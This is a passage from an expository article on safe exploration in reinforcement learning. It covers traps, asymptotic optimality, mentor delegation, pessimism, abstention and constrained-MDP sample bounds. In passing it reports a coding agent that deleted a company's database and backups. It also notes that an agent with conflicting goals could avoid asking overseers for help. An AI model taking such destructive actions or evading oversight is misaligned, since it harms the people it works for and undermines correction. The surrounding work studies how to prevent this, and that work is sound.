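| Forgiving regret, B good | 0 | 100 |
| Forgiving regret, B a trap | 0.5 | 0 |

Under the forgiving measure, the agent that enters the trap loses 0.5 in the round when it chooses B and nothing in the other 999. The worst-case regret is now 0.5 for trying B and 100 for refusing. A designer who minimised worst-case forgiving regret would therefore have the agent choose B. This fits Kosoy's observation that algorithms built for sublinear regret across sufficiently general environments end up entering every trap they encounter.

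The measure is useful for checking whether an agent has learned to make the best of its situation, but it is worthless as evidence that the agent learns safely. Leike concludes that in fully general environments, a standard of this kind is the only one that is demanding, achievable and independent of a prior.

### Why an agent that must become optimal tries everything

Lattimore and Hutter's standard is *asymptotic optimality*. In its strong form, it requires that

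V*(hₜ) − V(hₜ) → 0 as t grows, with probability one.

Here hₜ is the history before step t, V* is the highest expected discounted reward achievable from that point, and V is the agent's own expected discounted reward. Both values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The standard compares the agent only with what is still achievable after any damage it has done, so it is much weaker than sublinear regret. Even so, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent required to meet it in every environment will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

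The theorem makes two main assumptions. The agent must be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, meaning every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. The real environment must also contain no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1. The environment need not be an MDP, and nothing resets it.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that, with probability one, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a plan of fixed length would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation because it would mean a huge loss of abilities for an advanced agent in the real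 world, where even a pen gives a person the means of self-destruction.

The proof works by inventing a reward that the agent can't afford to miss.

1. Take any action, such as pressing a certain button, and suppose the agent presses it nine times and never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the tenth press, after which every reward is 1 forever. This environment is computable too, so the agent has to become optimal in it.
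3. The agent never presses a tenth time, so its experience is the same in both environments. In the second one, the best policy would press the button and have a value of 1. The agent's value stays below 1 by some margin, because the real environment contains no heaven. The gap never closes, which contradicts the guarantee.
4. The agent must therefore press the button infinitely often. The same goes for every plan of any length, which Cohen and colleagues show by extending the argument one step at a time.
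5. If destruction stays accessible, one of these plans destroys the agent with probability at least ε on each attempt. The chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero. With ε at 1%, it is 0.7% after 500 attempts.

A similar result holds for agents that only have to become optimal on average over time. The theorem applies to at least one agent that had already been designed, by Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. That agent meets the strong standard, provided that it doesn't look further and further ahead as time passes. It explores more when it expects to learn more, and its exploration becomes ever rarer but never stops.

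The theorem does not specify when the harm will happen, so it may be too remote to worry a designer. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t also never stops exploring, but it explores only about 14 times in its first million steps. It would need around e⁵⁰⁰ steps to explore 500 times, far more than any machine will ever run. The proof also depends on worlds in which the tenth press of a button brings enormous reward. Nobody takes such worlds seriously, and an agent that dismisses them from the start is not covered by the theorem. But that agent loses the guarantee too, and its designer has to decide which worlds it may dismiss.

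Given their result, Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring once the risk no longer seems worth taking, even though such an agent can't be asymptotically optimal. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, which he never tested. Their argument makes the earlier agent, which gave up on the better arm after two failures, easier to defend.

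### Keeping a way back

If no guarantee covers traps, a designer can try to keep the agent away from places it can't leave. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) defined safety this way in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if, whenever someone recalls the agent, some return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ under the agent's beliefs about the environment. For a robot helicopter, that means being able to land safely whenever the experiment ends.

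A list of safe states isn't enough to keep an agent safe, because a state may be safe to pass through once but not repeatedly. Nor is knowing that some way back exists. If the way home is either up or left and the agent can't tell which, it may well pick the wrong one. Planning with average probabilities is a subtler error. If a slope has a 50% chance of being climbable, averaging treats each attempt as having a 50% chance of success, so the agent expects to get up it eventually. But the slope is either climbable or it isn't, so trying again doesn't help.

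Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. They therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly, though it makes their method sometimes more cautious than necessary. In a simulation of a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, the rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. An ordinary exploration method soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty about the terrain by 3,214 units, compared with 7,680 for the safe method at δ = 0.98 and 35,975 at δ = 0.70. Planning with average probabilities did as badly as ignoring safety. Caution can therefore improve exploration, at least on terrain like this, because a rover that gets stuck stops gathering information.

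Later methods differ in what the agent has to know at the start. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) predicts the safety of unvisited states from similar ones, and sends the agent only to states that are very probably safe and allow a safe return. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, let the agent learn about a dangerous action from a similar harmless one, as a tightrope walker practises on a low rope. They insist that the guarantee cover all of training. This matters because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through 10,000 steps unharmed.

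Roderick and colleagues also exclude what they call "safe islands", regions that are harmless but have no safe exit, and they compare the agent only with the best policy that stays within the returnable area. In the A/B example, a good B with no way back to A would be a safe island, so the agent would never try it. Its regret would be T/10 if B is good and zero if B is a trap. The worst case is only a fifth more than T/12, the lowest worst-case regret any algorithm can achieve. But if a good B gave a reward of 5 per round instead of 0.6, never trying it would lead to a regret of 4.5T, while the best algorithm's worst-case regret would be 0.45T. Requiring a way back therefore adds little to worst-case regret when the agent has little to gain from B, but can add a lot otherwise.

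### Good actions that nobody can undo

Ray and colleagues raised this objection. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) illustrates it with an agent that has to make an omelette. If the agent must never make its starting state unreachable, it can't break an egg, however high the reward. The paper instead suggests a penalty for such effects that is large enough to stop the agent from knocking over a vase to save a few seconds, but too small to stop it from cooking. The agent can then make the omelette, but the difficulty of choosing a penalty returns.

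Moldovan and Abbeel's rule is less rigid, since δ can be below one, but it still depends only on whether the agent can return, not on whether the trip was worthwhile. It also protects only what the designer includes in the state description. In the Mars simulation, a state is a square of ground, so a rover that crushed a valuable rock sample on the way would still count as able to return.

*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no test with the cost of undoing an action. It separates actions that the agent can reliably undo within a budget from those it can undo only with luck or not at all. The agent can refer an action that fails this test to a person instead of refusing it, so the cook could ask before breaking the eggs. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database would also have had to ask, but only if it had first worked out that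 the same command would delete the backups.

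## What an agent can guarantee by asking for help or abstaining

The proof that traps force linear regret assumes that the agent can learn about option B only by trying it. Often a person already knows what B does, and the agent can learn from that person without taking the risk itself. Researchers call such a person, or a system in the same role, a *mentor*. (Kosoy's word is "advisor".)

Suppose that in the A/B example the mentor never takes B if it is a trap, and takes it in one round out of ten if it is good. The agent starts out considering the two cases equally likely. Whenever it would otherwise try B, it hands the round to the mentor and watches. If the mentor takes B, B must be good, and the agent can use it from then on. If the mentor takes A 44 times in a row, the probability that B is good falls below 1% and the agent gives up on B. This agent never enters the trap. If B is good,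 the agent has a 1% chance of wrongly giving up on it, which adds about T/1,000 to its expected regret over T rounds. Without a mentor, no algorithm could guarantee expected regret below T/12.

### Delegating the doubtful actions

Kosoy turned this idea into an algorithm for MDPs. The agent has N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes both how the environment responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. The agent knows each state's reward and starts by treating all the hypotheses as equally likely. It then proceeds as follows.

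1. It divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it samples a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling.
2. At each step, it looks up the best long-run action under the sampled hypothesis.
3. It checks that action against every hypothesis still on the list. If the mentor would never take the action under one of them, the agent delegates the step, which means that the mentor acts and the agent watches. Otherwise the agent takes the action itself.
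4. It updates its beliefs from the new state and, if it delegated, from the mentor's choice.
5. It drops any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η. If that removes the sampled hypothesis, then until the interval ends the agent takes only actions that the mentor might take under every remaining hypothesis, and delegates if there are none.

The mentor must never take an action that leads to a trap, and in every state it must take a best long-run action with probability greater than some ε. It can otherwise be quite bad at the task. In a bandit, where no arm is a trap, a mentor who pulls arms at random meets both conditions. An agent that always delegated to that mentor would have linear regret, so Kosoy's agent has to learn to do better than its mentor.

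The check in step 3 keeps the agent out of traps. An action passes only if the mentor might take it under every hypothesis on the list. If the true hypothesis is on the list, the real mentor might take that action too, and since the real mentor never enters a trap, the action can't lead to one. The chance that the agent has dropped the true hypothesis by mistake is at most about ηN.

Delegation also becomes rare. The agent delegates when the mentor would take the action fairly often under the sampled hypothesis but never under another, so watching the mentor gives evidence about which hypothesis is right. The agent's initial uncertainty, measured as entropy, is ln N, and each delegation reduces it by at least order ηε on average. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of order ln N / (ηε).

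A smaller η makes a fatal error less likely but requires more delegation. H is again the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ. When η shrinks in proportion to H^(−1/4), regret grows as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations as H^(1/4). Ignoring constant factors, a horizon of a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000 and about 32 delegations.

The constants are large, however. Leaving out one unspecified factor, the regret bound is informative only if H exceeds

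N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1),

where A is the number of actions and t measures the loss from a mistake that the agent can recover from. With four actions, ε = 0.1 and t = 10, the horizon has to exceed about 6,800 steps for two hypotheses and 355 million for ten. Any realistic list would be far longer than ten, so the theorem shows that learning among traps is possible without giving a practical estimate of how long it takes.

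### Assuming the worst about anything new

The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) can consider infinitely many possible worlds, such as all those that a computer program could describe, instead of a finite list. It ranks them from most to least probable and keeps the top ones until their probabilities add up to at least β, say 95%. Then it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of those worlds. This is the maximin rule, restricted to worlds that the agent considers reasonably likely.

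A pessimistic agent explores very little, so it gets its new information from the mentor. At each step it samples one possible world and one possible description of the mentor, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers and the mentor takes the step. Values lie between 0 and 1, and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.7 and the agent's worst case is 0.4, the agent defers with probability 15%. It also defers whenever its own worst case is zero.

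Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring goes to zero. Their safety theorem covers a broad class of events that have never happened before. For any such event, the designers can set β high enough that, with a probability as close to one as they like, the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designers don't have to be able to define the event, which matters because they can't list every possible disaster.

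This is the tenth-press argument from the previous section in reverse. A grim world could behave exactly like the real one until the new event happens, and then give zero reward forever. Until the event, every observation is equally likely in both worlds, so the ratio of their probabilities never changes. Suppose the agent considers the real world 1,000 times as probable as the grim one, and has become nearly certain of everything except which of the two it is in. With β at 95%, the agent ignores the grim world because the real one already covers 95% of its belief. With β at 99.95%, it has to include the grim world, and then any plan that soon brings about the event looks almost worthless.

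A high β also makes the agent avoid harmless novelties. The agent considers worlds where pressing a new doorbell ends badly, just as it considers worlds where mixing two new chemicals does, so it avoids both until the mentor has tried them. How high β needs to be depends on the agent's prior, which designers may find as hard to judge as the danger itself. The calculations are also intractable in general. Cohen and Hutter accept this in exchange for the guarantee and hope that approximations will preserve the guarantee in practice.

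### Keep asking, or almost certainly fail

Intractable calculations over possible worlds led Plaut and colleagues to look for an agent that only has to recognise unfamiliar situations. In their paper on avoiding catastrophe, the payoff in each round is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, provided that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T = the probability of getting through all T rounds.

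Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The multiplication makes this standard much stricter than ordinary no-regret. An agent that runs a risk of 1/√T in each of T planned rounds is no-regret by the usual definition, but with 10,000 rounds it runs a 1% risk in each and is practically certain to fail. Plaut and colleagues therefore require total regret, not just average regret, to go to zero as T grows.

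The agent never observes the payoffs, since in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. It can only ask what the mentor would do in the current situation. To use the answers in other situations, it relies on an assumption called *local generalization*. Under this assumption, if the agent copies an action that the mentor took in a situation at distance D from the current one, the probability of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L·D, for some constant L, from the probability if the mentor chose the action in the current situation.

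Even with this assumption and a perfect mentor, an agent that asks less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof uses a problem in which the mentor's answers are useful only very close to where the agent asked. Here is a version with a million rounds and L = 1.

1. Each situation is a random point between 0 and 1, and there are two actions. Cut the line into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one action is perfectly safe. The other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle.
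2. Which action is safe varies from section to section without any pattern, so an answer in one section is no help in the others.
3. An agent that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections where it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time.
4. It therefore makes around 450,000 risky choices with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. These risks add up to about 11, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11), or roughly 1 in 77,000. The mentor's chance is 100%.

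In the general proof, the number of sections grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than the number of rounds. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe then goes to zero for every algorithm that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds.

No real mentor switches back and forth 10,000 times without a pattern, and the positive result covers mentors with simpler policies. For example, a driver who brakes whenever the car ahead is closer than a certain distance follows a policy that one number can describe. Learning theorists measure the complexity of a set of policies by its *VC dimension* or its *Littlestone dimension*, which both reflect how many arbitrary combinations of choices the set can produce. An ordinary online learner can succeed if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are random and not too concentrated.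 According to Plaut and colleagues' summary, a set of policies that is learnable without catastrophic risk under these conditions is also learnable with it, if the agent has a mentor and can transfer knowledge between similar inputs.

The algorithm combines two safeguards. The first is *Hedge*, a standard learning method that assigns a weight to every candidate policy. The agent asks the mentor in a small random share of rounds and reduces the weight of each policy that would have chosen differently. It then draws a policy according to the weights and proposes that policy's action. The second safeguard is a distance test. The agent finds the nearest recorded situation in which the mentor took the proposed action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor what to do and does it.

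Hedge keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance test keeps the harm from each mistake small. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, total regret over T rounds shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. With n = 1 and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the agent's risk of catastrophe is about one percentage point higher than the mentor's, and it asks 100,000 questions.

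### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent could avoid harm by always abstaining. In their later paper on MDPs, Plaut and colleagues show how an agent can also earn reward when some actions are irreversible and nothing resets it. Regret here is the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's when both start in the same state and each continues from the states its own actions lead to. It therefore includes all the reward the agent loses by entering a trap.

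The proof uses three reductions to convert an ordinary learning algorithm into a safe one. Suppose there are a million steps, one dimension and L = 1, and that the ordinary learner would make one mistake in total if the mentor corrected it after every step.

1. **Learning from fewer answers.** The agent asks at random in k of the T steps and trains the learner only on those. This multiplies the number of mistakes by about T/k. With 32,000 questions, the agent makes about 32 mistakes.
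2. **Asking in unfamiliar situations.** The agent also asks whenever the nearest relevant answer is more than 0.001 away. Each remaining mistake then adds at most 0.001 to the risk of catastrophe, for a total of about 0.032.
3. **Counting reward.** The algorithm stays the same, but "catastrophe" now stands for ending up somewhere other than where the mentor's action would have led. In the worst case, that loses one unit of reward in every remaining step, or a million in total. Regret is therefore at most about 0.032 × 1,000,000 = 32,000.

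For the last reduction, Plaut and colleagues split regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states where the agent is. The second loss is small because the agent makes few mistakes. The first is small because the guarantee against catastrophe holds simultaneously for every definition of risk that satisfies local generalization, including one based on where actions lead. The car in the garage is therefore no counterexample, because although it avoids crashes, it soon ends up in different states from the mentor's.

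The general settings confirm the exponent in the main theorem. With T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random questions, the agent makes about T^(1/(2n+2)) mistakes. The distance threshold is T^(−1/(n+1)), so the total risk is about T^(−1/(2n+2)). Multiplying by T gives a regret of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

the same as the number of questions. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Exponent | Questions in a million steps (regret is the same) | Steps until the agent asks only 10% of the time |
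|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 3 | 7/8 | 178,000 | 100 million |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | 10²² |

In ten dimensions the agent asks for help in more than half of the first million steps, and the bound still allows it to lose more than half of the reward. It would do better to let the mentor take every step, which has no regret. The questions and the possible loss grow with the number of dimensions because the agent needs more answers to cover the space, and a camera image has far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with questions. They also acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because one of its steps takes too much computation.

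Unlike Kosoy's result, this one covers infinitely many states and needs no list of possible environments, but it sets a lower standard for the agent's performance. If the mentor avoids every trap but otherwise acts aimlessly, Kosoy's agent still approaches the reward of the best policy, while this theorem guarantees only that the agent learns to do as well as the mentor.

### When there is nobody to ask

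*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) considers an agent that has learned a policy in training and must now use it without a mentor. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either *commits*, following the trained policy, or *abstains*. Abstaining gives zero reward and no information. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but its possible loss is unlimited. A situation's distance from a central point, the origin, measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing is positive at the origin and changes by at most L per unit of distance.

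Two short proofs show why an agent needs caution here and where caution stops helping.

**An agent that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret.** Let the reward for committing be 1 − L × distance. Suppose the average distance is infinite, as under the *Cauchy distribution*, which resembles a bell curve but produces extreme values far more often. The expected loss from the first round is then at least L times the average distance, minus 1, which is infinite. Standard bandit algorithms begin by pulling every arm once, so they can also have infinite expected regret.

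**If every situation is far from the origin, no agent can guarantee sublinear regret.** Suppose all situations are at distance T, where T is the number of rounds. A coin toss decides whether committing always gives 1 or gives 1 − LT at that distance. The agent learns nothing about the result until it commits. If it ever commits, it has an even chance of losing at least LT − 1, so its expected regret is at least (LT − 1)/2. If it never commits, it has an even chance of missing T units of reward, so its expected regret is T/2. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, both values are about 500.

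Between these extremes, a fairly simple algorithm works.

1. Draw a ball of radius ln T around the origin and always abstain outside it.
2. Divide the ball into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)).
3. Commit inside a cube until the evidence shows that its average reward is negative, then abstain there permanently. The evidence is sufficient when the average reward so far is still below zero after adding one allowance for noise and another for differences within the cube.

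With a million rounds and one dimension, the radius is 13.8 and each "cube" is an interval of length 0.01. If L = 1, no single try can lose much more than 14. The agent is optimistic inside the ball, where it keeps trying a cube until the results rule it out, and pessimistic outside the ball, where it never tries.

When the situations are independent draws from one distribution, the expected regret is at most of order

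T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · P(distance ≥ ln T),

with a constant that depends on L and the noise. The second term counts the rounds in which the agent abstains because the situation is too unfamiliar. For any fixed distribution, both terms grow more slowly than T. With Cauchy-distributed situations, about 4.6% lie beyond 13.8, so the agent abstains in some 46,000 of a million rounds even if committing would have been fine. The first term is more of a problem. Even in one dimension, and with the constant set to 1, it exceeds T until T reaches about 24 million, while an agent that always abstains never loses more than T.

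The algorithm did much better than its bound in Liaw and Plaut's simulations, which ran for up to 500,000 rounds in one dimension. They drew situations from either a normal or a Cauchy distribution, and set the reward for committing to either 1 everywhere or 1 minus the distance. A standard optimistic algorithm did well in three of the four combinations but had enormous losses in the fourth, where situations were Cauchy and the reward fell with distance. The cautious algorithm learned where to commit in that case and also did well in the other three, so its caution lost little when nothing was dangerous. These were simple illustrations that used known values of L and the noise, which a designer would rarely have.

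The radius of the ball grows with the number of rounds, so a designer who plans a longer run also accepts larger single losses. A loss of 14 is trivial for an agent that can earn up to 1 in each of a million rounds. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no mistake in their model is irreparable in an absolute sense, because a long enough run can make up for any loss. The model does not cover traps that last as long as the run.

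### Can anyone supply what the guarantees require?

Kosoy's agent needs a mentor who never enters a trap. An earlier post on the method, *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, concedes that this is unrealistic for humans. It adds that the method is unsuitable for using AI to prevent catastrophes, because it assumes a mentor who can already avoid them all. Plaut and colleagues allow a fallible mentor, but they measure the agent against that mentor, so low regret doesn't show that the agent is safe if the mentor is dangerous. They think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better to abandon the application.

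A person who acts safely may still approve dangerous actions when supervising. Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor may fail to recognise a disastrous sequence of actions, even one too complicated for the mentor to stumble into alone. For example, an engineer who would never delete the backups may still approve a long script that does. Having the mentor choose the action, as in all three methods above, is therefore safer than having the mentor approve the agent's choice.

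Mentors also have limited time. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that one person could supervise many agents if each asked only when it needed to, but acknowledges that this fails when there are too many agents per person. People may also answer too slowly, so an agent needs a safe way to wait. Plaut also accepts the objection that an agent whose goals conflict with its designers' could avoid asking, and presents asking for help as something to build in during training, not as a way to catch a hostile system afterwards.

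The agent needs a meaningful measure of similarity between situations. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place the two cases far apart. The agent needs exact distances in the right terms, though it doesn't need to know how to describe every situation in those terms. In practice, this amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

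Near misses are particularly difficult because two cars that pass within inches of each other are in almost the same situation as two cars that collide. Plaut notes that assumptions of gradual change capture such cases poorly, and he lists learning from near misses as an open problem. A designer can always make the assumption hold by choosing a large enough L, but the agent then has to ask about nearly everything to get the same guarantee.

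Experiments give some idea of how well existing detectors work. Plaut and his co-authors trained an agent in CoinRun, a simple video game, on levels where the coin was always at the far right. It collected the coin about 95% of the time. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall, because it had learned to go right rather than to fetch the coin. They then let the agent hand over to a mentor for the rest of a level and compared rules for when to do so. Some established detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than asking at random. Two rules worked best. One was to ask when no action had a high probability under the agent's policy. The other was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, which makes help more likely the longer a level takes. This second rule works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun, and help would often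 come too late if it killed the player.

This is a serious problem for the guarantees, because putting a small yellow coin in a new place barely changes the image but completely changes what the agent should do. Language models may offer a better signal. Plaut reports that when 15 models were tested on multiple-choice questions, the probability a model gave its chosen answer helped predict whether the answer was right. For models trained to chat, the probabilities did not match the actual success rates, but an agent that only has to decide when to ask for help can use a signal that tends to be lower when its answer is wrong. However, multiple-choice questions are much simpler than long tasks, and a wrong answer to one doesn't change the next question.

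For Liaw and Plaut's agent, abstaining always gives a reward of exactly zero. That suits a program that declines to make a trade, but a car at full speed on a motorway can't safely do nothing, and neither can a surgical robot halfway through an operation. Plaut says that abstaining can mean switching to any fallback policy known to be safe. Much work on constrained MDPs also assumes that such a policy is available. Someone then has to find a fallback that is safe from every state in which the agent might need it.

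Plaut and his co-authors also tested abstention by language-model agents on 144 simulated tasks with tools such as web browsers. When the prompt gave precise instructions on when to quit, the average safety score across 12 models rose by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. A prompt that only mentioned the option of quitting raised safety by 0.17. The test had no comparison prompt that asked for caution without mentioning quitting, so part of the gain may come from the reminder to be careful. Quitting leaves a database intact if the agent has not yet touched it, but it comes too late to prevent damage if the agent has deleted the old copy and not yet restored the new one.

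## How much more experience safe learning needs

An agent with nobody to ask has to learn from its own trials, and a safety requirement rules out some of the most informative ones. It should therefore need more experience than an agent that may try anything. Researchers have worked out fairly precisely how much more for constrained MDPs, in which the agent maximises reward under a limit on expected cost. The amount depends on how far below the limit the agent can keep its expected cost, and on whether every policy it runs during training must stay within the limit or only the final one.

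### When only the final policy has to be safe

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, consider an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, where each step brings a reward and a cost between 0 and 1. After training, the agent returns a policy whose expected total reward per episode must be within ε of what the best safe policy earns. If the returned policy may also exceed the cost limit by up to ε, their algorithm needs about

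SAH³/ε² episodes.

This bound, like the others below, leaves out constants and logarithms. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.5, it comes to 320,000 episodes. In the worst case, an agent without any constraint needs just as many, so a constraint that the agent may slightly violate adds essentially no episodes.

If the returned policy must not exceed the limit at all, the number rises to

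SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) episodes.

The *largest margin*, ρ, is how far below the limit the safest possible policy stays. Requiring zero violation multiplies the experience needed by H²/ρ². With H = 10 steps per episode, the same example needs 4 times as many episodes (1.28 million) at ρ = 5 and 100 times as many (32 million) at ρ = 1.

The extra factor comes from a buffer. The agent knows the costs only approximately, so it has to aim for a cost limit lower than the real one by some amount b.

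1. One way to meet the stricter limit is to take the best safe policy and replace it with the safest policy in a fraction b/ρ of episodes. This lowers the expected cost by at least b.
2. Each replaced episode loses at most H in reward, so the average loss is at most Hb/ρ.
3. To keep that loss below ε/2, the buffer can be at most ερ/(2H), which is the size that Liu and colleagues use. With H = 10, ρ = 1 and ε = 0.5, it is 0.025.
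4. The agent must therefore estimate costs to within about 0.025 instead of 0.5. The number of episodes grows with the square of the precision, which gives the factor H²/ρ².

Liu and colleagues carry over a lower bound from a closely related setting, and it implies that no algorithm can avoid this factor in general. Their algorithm also needs ρ as an input, and a designer will rarely know ρ before training.

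Neither result guarantees safety during training. The algorithm returns a mixture policy, which picks one of the training policies at random at the start of each episode. Its expected cost is therefore the average over all of training, and it can stay within the limit even if half of the policies in it don't. As before, timid episodes offset reckless ones in the average, but here the user keeps running the reckless policies after training ends.

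HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, argued that the number of samples matters more when there are constraints, because the agent breaks them while it learns. Their bound grew with S² instead of S, but they found that extra constraints add very little to the number of samples needed. The agent can use the same data for every constraint, and needs only enough additional data to be confident that none of its estimates is badly wrong. In the 20-state example, with a 5% chance of failure, 100 constraints require only about 27% more samples than one by their formula.

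### Limiting violations without a safe starting point

An agent that starts with no information about its environment can't be sure of staying within the limit from the first episode, as Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) point out in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*. But it can keep the total violation small. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, count only the episodes above the limit toward this total, so episodes below the limit don't offset them.

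The FlexDOME method adjusts a penalty during training and adds a buffer that shrinks over time. Early on, when its estimates are poor, the agent aims well below the limit. A safe episode does not cancel a violation in another, so it is not enough for the buffers to add up to more than the errors. Suppose the errors in three episodes are 10, 5 and 2, and the buffer is 6 each time. The buffers total 18 and the errors 17, but the first episode is still 4 over the limit. FlexDOME therefore makes its buffer shrink no faster than the errors do.

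Zuo and colleagues compare it with earlier methods, counting the same way for each. The figures below come from applying their rates to a million episodes, with every constant set to 1.

| Method | Regret | Total violation | Does the latest policy converge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damped Lagrangian method of Müller and colleagues | 380,000 | 380,000 | Yes |
| A similar method, also from 2024 | 139,000 | 139,000 | Yes |
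| Two methods from 2025 | 1,000 | 1,000 | No |
| FlexDOME | 100,000 | Nearly constant | Yes |

"Nearly constant" means that the total hardly grows with the number of episodes, though it depends on the environment and could still be large. FlexDOME also loses far more reward than the 2025 methods. On these figures, it loses an extra 99,000 units of reward to avoid about 1,000 units of violation, so it is the better choice only if one unit of violation is worse than losing roughly 100 units of reward.

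### When every episode has to be safe

To stay within the limit from the first episode, the agent needs a *baseline policy*, which is safe but may earn little. It can then test a new policy by mixing the two. At the start of each episode it tosses a weighted coin and follows whichever policy comes up until the episode ends. The probability of running the baseline is

λ = (w − limit) / (w − baseline cost),

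where w is a pessimistic estimate of the new policy's expected cost, the highest value that the data still allow. Suppose the limit is 0.5, the baseline costs 0.4 and w is 0.9. Then λ = 0.4/0.5, so the baseline runs 80% of the time. Even if the new policy is as bad as feared, the expected cost is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5, exactly the limit.

The other 20% of episodes provide data about the new policy. If that data lowers w to 0.6, the baseline's share of episodes falls to 50%. Once w reaches 0.5, the agent no longer needs the baseline.

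How quickly the agent can learn this way depends on how far the baseline is below the limit. This distance is called the *initial margin* and is usually written d, although d stood for the limit itself earlier. In the example, d is 0.1 and the new policy may be 0.4 over the limit, so each trial of it takes four baseline episodes to balance. If d were 0.05, it would take eight. An agent whose baseline is only just safe therefore spends most of its time repeating the policy it already knows.

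In *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Zuo and Stradi (2026) show that this simple method has a regret of order √T/d over T episodes, even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes. An earlier analysis of the method gave √T/d². They then improve on the method with an algorithm that looks for a better baseline before it tries to earn reward.

1. Assume that costs are as low as the data allow, and find the policy with the largest margin under that assumption.
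2. Assume that costs are as high as the data allow, and work out the margin of the same policy.
3. If this pessimistic margin is at least half the optimistic one, make the policy the new baseline. If the old baseline already has at least half the optimistic margin, keep it. Otherwise run the policy from step 1, mixed with the old baseline, and return to step 1 with the new data.
4. Once the search is over, use the ordinary mixing method with the chosen baseline.

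The chosen baseline has a margin of at least ρ/2, and the search takes about 1/(dρ) episodes. The total regret is of order

√T/ρ + 1/(dρ).

With a million episodes, d = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 2,000 + 20 = 2,020, compared with 10,000 for the simple method. The poor baseline affects only the small second term.

Zuo and Stradi also prove that no algorithm that keeps every episode safe can do better in general, apart from constants and logarithms. Their proof covers values of ρ up to 1/8, so only the upper bound applies to the example with ρ = 0.5. Each of the two terms comes from a pair of environments that the agent can't easily tell apart.

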